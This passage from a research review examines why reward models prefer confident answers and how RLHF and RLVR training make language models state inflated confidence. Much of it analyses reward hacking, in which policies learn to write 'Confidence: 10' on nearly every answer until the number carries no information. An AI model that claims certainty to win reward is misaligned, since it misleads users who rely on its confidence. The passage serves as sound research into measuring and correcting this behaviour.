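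In every other cell but one, the second number is also lower than the first. Some of this difference, which looks like a weak form of the right behaviour, is an artefact of using the plain correct answer's score twice. A question counts as ranked correctly when that score is higher than the wrong answers' scores, and the same score is then compared with the hedged copy's. A random error that raises it therefore makes the plain answer more likely to beat both the wrong answers and the hedged copy. Even a reward model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would show a difference. DeBERTa, which ranks these answers at about the level of guessing, shows one of 15 to 17 points on every question set, and most of the differences for the Skywork models are smaller than that.

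### Hedges and answer length

Hedged answers may score lower partly because they are longer. "The answer is 540" has four words, and its hedged copy has eleven, about 2.8 times as many. Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by lengthening correct GSM8K solutions by nearly the same factor, from 171 words to 477, and measuring how often each model still scored the correct solution above an incorrect one.

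For the three Skywork models, the longer solutions lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 14 points and hedges lowered it by 23 to 31 points, so length is unlikely to explain the whole loss from hedges. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points from length and 22.6 from hedges, so length could explain all of its loss from hedges. DeBERTa gained 34 points when the correct solution was longer, yet it still scored plain answers above longer, hedged ones, so the hedges lowered its scores more than the added length raised them. These comparisons are rough because the questions and answer formats differ, and because a model may treat a few extra words in a short answer differently from 300 extra words in a worked solution.

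### Confidence labels and the Spearman values

The table puts each unmodified model's Spearman correlation from the confidence-label test beside its loss from hedges and its accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Spearman correlation, confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 9.4 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 30.6 | 0.068 |
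| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 23.1 | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 22.6 | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 27.1 | 0.350 |

The 95% intervals extend less than 0.01 either side of each value, so the differences between the models are real and DeBERTa's value is indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.350 is still modest. Its square is about 0.12, which as a rough guide means correctness accounts for an eighth of the variation in the preferred label.

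Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest correlation and the second-largest loss from hedges. Both are possible because a correlation depends on when a preference changes, not on how common it is. In the test with hedges on PlausibleQA, the model preferred the plain correct answer on 98.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and on 87.2% of the others. If it ranked 70% of the questions correctly, the correlation between ranking correctly and preferring the plain version would be only 0.25, but it would prefer the plain version on 95% of all questions. Under the same assumption, AllenAI-Llama-8B would have a correlation of 0.59 and would prefer the plain version on 66%.

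The label test also never compares a labelled answer with a wrong one. It shows which of three labels a reward model scores highest on a given answer, but not whether a "low" label would erase a correct answer's lead. The hedge test measures whether hedging erases that lead. A reward model could deduct a tenth of a point for the wrong label and three points for "I'm not entirely sure", and so do well on the label test and badly on the hedge test.

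Fein and colleagues calculate the correlation across all four question sets together, which can raise it even if the correlation within each set is zero. Suppose that a reward model ranks 90 out of 100 questions correctly on one set and 30 out of 100 on another, and that it prefers "high" on 90% of the first set and 30% of the second, regardless of whether it ranked the particular question correctly. The correlation within each set is zero, but the correlation over all 200 questions is 0.375. A preference for high confidence on subjects that the reward model handles well is a useful kind of calibration, but it would not help a policy separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject. Separate correlations for each question set would show how much of the 0.350 comes from differences between the sets.

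### Numbers and words as carriers of confidence

The reward models preferred high confidence in both the tests with numbers and the tests with hedges. In the number tests, ArmoRM favoured the high number on 87% of rejected responses, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B on 59%. In the hedge tests, the models preferred the unhedged wrong answer on 66% (DeBERTa) to 95% (Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Llama-8B) of the questions, averaged over the four question sets.

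These ranges overlap, but the tests measure different things. The number test compares a statement of high confidence with one of low confidence, while the hedge test compares an expression of doubt with no statement of confidence at all. A reward model that rewards "Confidence: 9" and ignores "Confidence: 2" would look biased in the number test. A similar model that rewards "I'm certain" and ignores "I'm not sure" would show no bias in the hedge test, because no answer in that test claims certainty. The hedge results are evidence that reward models penalise doubt, but they don't show whether the same models also reward strong claims of certainty.

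Stating confidence as a number keeps the two texts the same length and makes the level of confidence easy to vary. Hedges need no special instruction and look like ordinary writing, so they are closer to what a reward model scores in everyday chat.

Fein and colleagues' labels could have linked reward models' bias toward high numbers to their bias against hedges, because the labels use words instead of Leng and colleagues' numbers, with a very similar prompt. But the results give only the correlations, not the share of answers on which each label won. Neither ArmoRM nor Tulu-2-DPO-7B is among the five models in the hedge test, so the published figures don't show whether the first bias predicts the second in the same model.

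### Agreement and variation across models

The most consistent finding is that reward models prefer confident answers. This preference appears in models built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeBERTa, and in a model trained with DPO. Newer and more accurate models also have it. Hedges lowered the accuracy of the four newer models in Fein and colleagues' study by 23 to 31 points, and the model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard had a larger drop than two of the others. Accuracy on that benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model treats expressions of uncertainty.

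The size of the preference varies widely, partly because of the base model. The Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet on PlausibleQA Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer on 23.9% of questions and Skywork-Llama-8B on 8.3%. Their label correlations differ by a factor of nearly two, but the model that did better on PlausibleQA has the worse correlation. Size may also matter. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B lost more accuracy to hedges than Skywork-Qwen-8B and had a lower correlation, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. Results vary as much between question sets as between models, so a single question set can make a reward model look much better or worse than it is.

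Fein and colleagues tested five publicly available reward models with at most 8 billion parameters each, so their results don't extend directly to larger reward models or to those that companies train privately for their own assistants. Their questions all had checkable answers, and the scored responses were one sentence long. The evidence on open-ended requests comes from Leng and colleagues' RewardBench test, where a rejected response may still be good.

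## Where the preference may come from

The tests show that reward models prefer high-confidence answers, but not why. Four causes could produce this preference, and they can act together. Each implies a prediction that the others don't.

| Possible cause | Prediction that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Human raters dislike doubt | Raters mark a hedged answer down even when nothing else about it changes |
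| Preference data almost never contain confidence scores | Some reward models favour high numbers and others favour low ones |
| Confident wording tends to accompany good answers | The preference shrinks when developers rebalance the data so that wording no longer predicts the label |
| The reward model often can't tell right from wrong | The preference for confident wrong answers shrinks when the reward model can check the answer |

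Reward models may prefer confident answers because raters dislike doubt, or because confident wording is linked to good answers. Missing scores and poor judgement can explain only why training fails to correct the preference.

### Punished doubt and rewarded certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with three kinds of wording. Weakeners express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"), strengtheners express certainty ("I'm certain it's"), and plain statements do neither. They gave a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant 183 questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening phrase of a response, such as "I think it's", without the answer.

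In a separate experiment, 25 people saw obscure capital-city questions with the same kind of opening from an AI agent. They chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later.

| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The reward model scored answers with "I'm certain it's" 3.2 points lower than plain ones, and answers expressing doubt a further 2.7 points lower. These scores fit a penalty on doubt much better than a bonus for certainty, although neither explains the penalty on strengtheners. The people relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones, which suggests that an answer without any marker already sounds certain, so a bonus for certainty may be unnecessary.

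The number test by Leng and colleagues has no copy of the answer without a stated confidence, so a reward model with this pattern of scores would appear to reward confidence.

Zhou and colleagues tested one old reward model on fragments that contain no answer. The 2026 reward models penalized hedges in complete answers, which is better evidence that expressing doubt lowers reward. The evidence that expressing certainty doesn't raise reward still comes mainly from the fragments.

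### Human raters

Zhou and colleagues also examined the four preference datasets behind the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. They chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. The labels thus contain a mild bias against hedging and none in favour of strengtheners.

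This bias is far smaller than the one in the reward scores. If hedged text won 45.5% of its comparisons with plain text, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest at a score gap of about 0.18, but the reward model's gap was about 5.9. Some of the difference may come from the fragments, which are quite unlike the texts the reward model was trained on.

The labels also can't show that a response lost because it hedged, since hedged responses may have been worse in other ways. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone by giving language models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the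 true error rates.

Crowdworkers gave cautious responses the lowest quality ratings and rated assertive responses only slightly higher than ordinary ones. They missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious responses. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

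Besides changing the tone, the instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of error rates, but the remaining responses still differed in length and content. Their error findings are more reliable than the quality ratings because the researchers' own check gives a baseline for each tone.

Raters behave differently when they have a reference answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a study of language models as judges, nine people used reference answers to mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 87.3% for the three who marked plain versions, 87.3% for the three who marked versions with strengtheners, and 87.0% for the three who marked versions with weakeners. With 300 judgements for each wording, the 0.3-point difference is one judgement. The margin of error is nearly four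 points, so the study could have missed a small bias but not a large one.

Expressed doubt therefore seems to influence raters mainly when checking the facts takes effort, as it often does in preference labelling. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, assumes that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty. The evidence for this is limited, because none of these studies changed only the hedge and then asked raters without an answer key which response they preferred.

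### Language models as labellers

When a language model writes the preference labels, its reaction to hedges affects those labels. The same 2024 study introduced EMBER, a benchmark for this problem. In one part, the judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer and has to pick the correct one without a reference answer. The table shows how often five judges chose correctly when the wrong answer had no markers of certainty or doubt.

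| Judge | Correct answer plain (%) | Correct answer with strengthener (%) | Correct answer with weakener (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

Every judge did worse when the correct answer carried a strengthener, and worse still when it carried a weakener. The reward scores of Zhou and colleagues follow the same order. The effect is smaller in the stronger judges but still substantial. A weakener on the correct answer raised GPT-4o's error rate from 6.7% to 11.7%. In another comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred the outputs of a stronger GPT model to those of a weaker one 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to the stronger model's outputs.

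These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have a smaller bias. The study also didn't train a reward model on the judges' verdicts. But in Llama-3-8B's labels, a plain wrong answer beats a hedged correct one more than half the time, so a reward model trained on them would probably learn the same preference.

### Missing confidence scores

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets "generally lack" prompts that ask for a confidence score and responses that contain one, but they don't give a count. If they are right, the training loss almost never compares "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2" on the same answer, so the reward model isn't trained on how the number should affect the score. Its reaction to the number must come from other things it has learned, such as the use of numbers in ratings or the treatment of doubt expressed in words.

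A reward model that wasn't trained on stated confidence could favor either high or low numbers. Tulu-2-DPO-7B's weak preference for high numbers looks much like such an untrained reaction, but ArmoRM's strong preference doesn't. All the reward models in that study leaned towards high confidence, so something besides missing data must be pushing them in that direction.

A scarcity of training examples can't explain the penalty on hedges, because hedges do appear in preference data. About one response in twenty contained a weakener in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. The explanation applies to numerical scores, but nobody has tested it separately even there. A direct test would count the confidence scores in the training data of several reward models and check whether the models with fewer examples react less predictably.

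### Confident wording as a clue to a good answer

A reward model learns any feature that helps predict which response the annotator chose. Confident wording may be such a feature even if no rater cares about it, because confident answers are more often right. Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the wording of the answers. Answers with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) were correct 53% of the time, and answers with weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) 32%. If a pair contains one answer of each kind, their correctness is independent, and exactly one is right, it is the confident one about 71% of the time.

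Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its quality rating. They point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since assertive responses may be better or raters may perceive better responses as more assertive. The link also varies between models. Cohere's Command 52B reached a given quality rating with less assertive responses than Llama 2 13B did.

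Refusals may strengthen the association. They lowered the quality ratings more than any other type of error in the same study, and some hedges begin with the same words as refusals. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" was the second most common weakener that Zhou and colleagues collected, and "I cannot provide" is also a common way to refuse. A reward model that learns to give low scores to refusals might also give low scores to hedges with the same wording. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by comparing hedges that resemble refusals with hedges that don't, such as "perhaps it's".

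### How surface cues enter a reward model

The best evidence that reward models learn such clues from their data concerns length and formatting. In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56–63% of the time, and reward models turn this modest imbalance into a strong preference for length. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested whether changing the data would change such a bias. They trained a reward model based on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They then evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in three styles, from short to long and formatted.

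The reward model picked the better response 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the worse response had the richer style. A richer style often led it to pick the worse response.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network that still fitted the training data. For each training pair, they measured how its loss varied across these versions together with the loss on each part of the benchmark. They call the result a susceptibility,

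χ = −Cov( φ, ℓ − L ),

where φ is the loss on one part of the benchmark, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, and L is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do unusually well on that part of the benchmark, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight in training should reduce the benchmark loss. If they do unusually badly, χ is positive and more weight should increase it.

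The researchers then gave every pair a weight, calculated so that training with the weights should raise the loss where style helps and lower it where style misleads. They retrained the reward model with these weights, swapping the labels of the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style misleads, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it helps, and barely changed where the styles matched. The same weights had a similar effect on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but only a slight one on Llama 3.1 8B. The bias therefore depends on the data, and the base model affects how the data shape it.

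Wang and colleagues compared their weights with surface features of the responses: length, paragraphs, lists, headings, words in capitals and refusals. They did not include stated confidence or hedging. Their experiment shows that changing the influence of particular pairs can change a reward model's reliance on surface cues, but whether a preference for confidence arises the same way is untested. The same method could test this by replacing the style splits with the four confidence modes of Leng and colleagues.

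### Reward models that can't judge the answer

A reward model needs some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones if it is to reward confidence only where it is justified. The model that Wang and colleagues trained had little of this ability. When the styles were matched, it picked the correct response on 60.6% of maths pairs and 52.2% of code pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to treat stated confidence the same way on all of them. If more than 55% of answers are right, a stated confidence of 0.9 has a higher expected score than 0.2 under the quadratic grade for every answer, including those that turn out to be wrong. If fewer are right, 0.2 has the higher expected score for every answer. This inability alone therefore predicts a uniform preference, but not always one for high confidence.

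Some of Fein and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their label test, the correlations rose almost in step with the models' accuracy on RewardBench 2. The penalty on hedges showed no such pattern.

EMBER's other part is a more direct test, though of judges instead of reward models. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% and 73.7%, respectively, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Because the judges were given the right answer, not knowing it can't explain why Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o rejected so many hedged responses.

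None of these studies ran the same test on a reward model. It would be simple to put the correct answer in the prompt and score each response with high and low stated confidence, as in the two-by-two design. If the preference for confident wrong answers disappeared, it probably arose because the reward model lacked the correct answer. If the preference remained, the reward model would be reacting to the wording even when it could check the answer.

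## How training turns the preference into reward hacking

When developers train a policy against a biased reward model, the confidence the policy learns to express depends on the size of the confidence bonus and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### The best policy under a confidence bonus

The penalty in the RLHF objective is, on average, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a measure of how far apart the two are, so developers call β the KL coefficient. The best policy is the one behind DPO's implicit reward,

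π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

To see why it is the best, replace R in the objective with its equivalent from this formula, β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Then π_ref cancels and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so no policy does better than π*.

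Suppose a reference model ends an answer with "Confidence: 10" half the time and "Confidence: 2" the other half, and a reward model scores the first version 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of "10" over "2" rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the best policy writes "10" 99.3% of the time. The score for the answer itself is the same in both versions and cancels, so this percentage is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

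The table shows how the result changes with the starting share and with β, for the same bonus of 0.5.

| Share of "10" in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 92.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 57.5% | 94.3% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 11.0% | 60.0% |

The KL penalty is a weak defence here because changing the stated confidence adds so little to it. Stating full confidence 99.3% of the time instead of 50% adds about 0.065 to the penalty and about 0.25 to the reward. Improving the answers adds more to the penalty. If the reference model solves a maths problem 1% of the time, and a right answer also scores 0.5 higher than a wrong one, the best policy gets the problem right 60% of the time but states full confidence 99.3% of the time (bottom row). The 60% figure assumes that training finds the right answers.

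The bonus also makes stated confidence less informative about whether an answer is right. Suppose the reference model writes "10" on 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and "2" on the rest, for an AUC of 0.6. After the same bonus at β = 0.1, the shares rise to 99.6% and 99.0%, and the AUC falls to 0.503. The policy still writes "10" slightly more often when it is right, but almost every answer now gets a "10".

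Real training runs stop short of this optimum. Leng and colleagues made a single pass over 20,480 prompts, with β starting at 0.01 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for the open model Mistral-7B. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes and roughly how hard, but not where a run ends. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.05 pushes as hard as a bonus of 0.5 does at β = 0.1.

### Confidence before and after RLHF

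To test whether trained models claim more certainty, Leng and colleagues compared published versions of Llama3-8B after SFT and after PPO, and of Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

The SFT models spread their confidence ratings over a fairly wide range, while the models trained with PPO and DPO gave mostly high ratings. The researchers saw the same shift on five other question sets. Their charts of accuracy and confidence clearly show the direction of the shift but not its exact size.

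The Tulu result is a little surprising, because Tulu-2-DPO-7B's implicit reward measures what DPO changed, and in the earlier test it was higher for the high number on only about 60% of the prompts. A weak preference can still have a visible effect if the SFT model already leans towards high numbers, and the results below show that SFT models do.

These comparisons can't separate the reward model's bias from everything else that changed during training. For that, Leng and colleagues ran PPO themselves.

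### Asking for confidence during training

Each run started from the same SFT version of Llama3-8B and used the same reward model, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture. In the number test, this model favoured the high-confidence copy of 97% of chosen responses and 94% of rejected ones. The plain PPO run used ordinary prompts. A second run, which the paper labels PPO†, added an instruction to state a confidence score to 25% of the single-turn prompts. The reward model regularly scored answers with a confidence line only in the second run, so the policy could gain much from a higher number only in that run.

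The table gives results on six test sets when the models had to answer without any working. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE, then AUC.

| Test set | SFT | PPO | PPO† |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1221 / 0.8608 / 0.5184 | 0.1099 / 0.8843 / 0.5021 | 0.1046 / 0.8954 / 0.5 |
| SciQ | 0.873 / 0.0931 / 0.6067 | 0.911 / 0.0683 / 0.6507 | 0.904 / 0.0958 / 0.5047 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.7183 / 0.2075 / 0.5889 | 0.7641 / 0.1729 / 0.5815 | 0.7748 / 0.2222 / 0.5113 |
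| TruthfulQA | 0.4113 / 0.4613 / 0.5506 | 0.4651 / 0.425 / 0.5443 | 0.4406 / 0.5477 / 0.5246 |
| Object Counting | 0.483 / 0.5054 / 0.5212 | 0.491 / 0.508 / 0.4988 | 0.503 / 0.497 / 0.5 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.4798 / 0.4308 / 0.5175 | 0.5046 / 0.4078 / 0.4944 | 0.5009 / 0.4951 / 0.4975 |

The PPO† model almost certainly gave its confidence as "10" on every question in GSM8K and Object Counting. On both sets its AUC is exactly 0.5 and its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 (0.1046 + 0.8954 on GSM8K, 0.503 + 0.497 on Object Counting), as they do for any model that always gives full confidence.

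The figures allow hardly any exceptions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the model got 138 right and 1,181 wrong. A single "9" on a wrong answer would have made its AUC 0.5004, and a single "9" on a right answer would have made it 0.4964.

On the other test sets too, average confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, because ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence equals this sum when a model is overconfident in every bin, which is roughly the case for most of these runs. For PPO†, the sum is between 0.988 and 1.000 on all six sets, so the model probably wrote "10" on nearly every question, including on the sets where its AUC is a little above 0.5.

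The policy's accuracy stayed close to that of plain PPO. The average AUC of its confidence line fell from 0.551 after SFT, a weak signal, to 0.506, almost no signal. This fits the definition of reward hacking well because the policy moved towards text that the reward model scores higher, and the confidence score became useless for its stated purpose.

PPO† also scored slightly lower than plain PPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (7.81 against 8.00). Leng and colleagues attribute this to the repeated instruction, which makes the training prompts less varied. So the two runs differ in more than the opportunity to claim confidence, but less varied prompts wouldn't explain why the ratings all went to the top of the scale.

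### Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B compared

The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and also tested both models with a prompt that asked for a step-by-step explanation first. The next table shows averages over the six test sets. The first three columns give accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on average stated confidence. The last three give AUC.

| Model and prompt | Confidence, SFT | Confidence, PPO | Confidence, PPO† | AUC, SFT | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO† |
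|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answers | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.506 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.987 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.538 |
| Mistral-7B, direct answers | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.570 | 0.557 | 0.554 |

With direct answers, Llama3-8B's confidence rose about 95% of the way from its SFT level to 1, and most of that rise came when the training prompts asked for a score. Mistral-7B's confidence rose about a third of the way. Mistral-7B's average AUC fell only from 0.550 to 0.536, so its ratings kept most of the little information they had before.

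One possible reason, based on the derivation, is that Mistral-7B's β was five times as high. A reward bonus that would put 99.3% of the probability on the confident version at β = 0.01 would put only 73% on it at β = 0.05. But Mistral-7B's learning rate was also one-fifth as high, and a different reward model scored its answers. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the underlying model may matter too.

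Object Counting is an exception for Mistral-7B, but PPO isn't the reason. With direct answers, the SFT model already had an accuracy plus ECE of 0.9993 and an AUC of 0.4989 on that set, so it gave a confidence of "10" almost every time before any PPO. Both SFT models were very overconfident overall. In these experiments, the reward model's bias made that overconfidence worse, and in Llama3-8B it removed most of the remaining variation in stated confidence.

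### Whether plain PPO worsens calibration

Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO degrades calibration compared with SFT, raising ECE and lowering AUC. Their results support this only in part. Across 24 comparisons (two models, two kinds of prompt and six test sets), plain PPO raised ECE in 11 and lowered it in 13, while it lowered AUC in 15 and raised it in 9. With direct answers, for example, it lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.0931 to 0.0683 on SciQ and from 0.2075 to 0.1729 on CommonsenseQA.

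The ECE figures are misleading because PPO also made the models more accurate. On SciQ, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.873 to 0.911, and accuracy plus ECE rose from 0.966 to 0.979. That sum rose in all 24 comparisons, usually by about one percentage point. Plain PPO thus seems to raise the models' stated confidence slightly in every case, but it often raises their accuracy more.

The GSM8K results with step-by-step explanations are the clearest example. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.548 to 0.739 and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, but the lower ECE may overstate the gain in calibration. Its average stated confidence was at most 0.985 before and could have been as high as 0.996 after, and its AUC barely changed, from 0.514 to 0.523.

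The evidence therefore supports the claim that PPO raises stated confidence better than the claim that it worsens calibration. The reward model's reaction to confidence scores is also a less likely cause of the small rise in the plain runs, because the training prompts never asked for a score. Something else in the training, such as a general shift towards assertive text, must have caused at least part of the rise.

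### Overconfidence without a learned reward model

Models can also become more overconfident when training uses no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution of a maths problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward does not depend on how confidently an answer is worded, so any overconfidence that results must have another cause.

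In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on maths problems. During training, its average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These PCE figures are for token probability, averaged over five sets of maths problems on which the researchers also measured stated confidence.

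| Qwen3-8B, average of five maths sets | Accuracy (%) | ECE | PCE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The model's stated confidence became nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. This is about as bad as the PPO† result for Llama3-8B, although no learned reward model was involved here. ECE and PCE both fell, but that doesn't show that the confidence ratings improved, because accuracy also rose by 11 points and the highest possible average confidence went from 0.899 to 0.946.

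The PCE numbers need some caution because they don't match the paper's definition. Under that definition, PCE sums only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger, yet for token probability after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The published figures must use another weighting, perhaps one that counts only the overconfident answers. The rise in average confidence and the fall in AUC don't depend on the weighting.

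Ma and colleagues offer a proof that training on correctness alone causes overconfidence, but it shows only that the reward doesn't prevent a policy from collapsing, meaning that it puts all its probability on a single correct response. A collapsed policy is among the best ones. They argue that every optimal policy collapses if nothing rewards variety, but a policy that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions also earns the full reward. The proof also concerns the probability of the text, and it doesn't explain why a model would write a higher number next to its answer.

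If the reward depends only on the answer, the factor e^(R/β) in the formula for the best policy is the same for every confidence line that could follow that answer, so the best policy states its confidence as the reference model would. In practice, the trained models stated their confidence differently. Training adjusts weights that the answer and the confidence line share, so learning to produce one kind of text more decisively may carry over to the other. This is also a plausible explanation for the small rise under plain PPO, but neither study tests it.

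In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer multiple-choice questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and compared GRPO with SFT on the correct answer alone. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "unsafe".

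On CommonsenseQA, the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model was 16.8% before training, 14.8% after GRPO and 6.0% after SFT. Its accuracy was 80.5%, 83.8% and 81.3%, respectively. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set, although the abstract describes RLVR as producing "extremely overconfident models". The models were extremely overconfident both before and after GRPO, which improved their accuracy.

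Two further experiments explain why. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models and found that between 94.6% and 99.9% of them gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these were cautious. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the decision switched in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability is a poor indicator of whether that conclusion is right.

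That explanation applies to models that reason before they answer and to token probability. Stated confidence comes from a different part of the text, so it could still vary after a long chain of reasoning. The Llama3-8B results with step-by-step explanations suggest that it hardly varies after PPO†.

Neither of these studies rules out the reward model's bias as a cause. Llama3-8B's confidence moved much closer to 1 under PPO† than under plain PPO with the same reward model, as we would expect if the reward model were biased against low confidence scores. But given the RLVR results, a rise in confidence after RLHF isn't by itself evidence of a biased reward model. The cleanest test changes the reward model and keeps everything else fixed, including the training prompts, as the retraining method PPO-M does.

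### Confidence as a number and in words

The way a model has to express its uncertainty also affects how overconfident it looks. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, so nobody can know whether it is in the blue one. A matching version also rules out the red box, so the pencil must be in the blue one.

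Across 300 uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% when it had to complete a sentence in words, where "might" or "could" counted as uncertain. The rate was 27% when it could reply "I don't know" and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

The 80% may overstate the problem. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the model had to give the number without first writing an answer. Unlike the words, a 5 could mean either "I am sure that the pencil is in the blue box" or "I am sure that the story doesn't settle it".

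The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, and found 20 that push the model towards words such as "might". Strengthening these features corrected up to 32 of 34 stories where the model had wrongly written a confident sentence. The same change turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", but moved only 1 of 241 wrong ratings below 5. On those rating questions, the model gave the number 5 an average probability of 0.95, which left the features little room to change the rating.

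Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is this model's default and that a small set of features overrides it when the input calls for doubt. They tested only the finished version of one small model, with its reasoning mode off. Without a version from before reinforcement learning, they can't tell whether a reward model, a correctness reward or the original training text made certainty the default. Like Leng and colleagues, they found that ratings on a numerical scale cluster at the top. But a model that always writes "10" may still use "might" sensibly in a sentence, so clustered ratings don't prove that the model fails to express doubt in ordinary prose.

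### Effects on users

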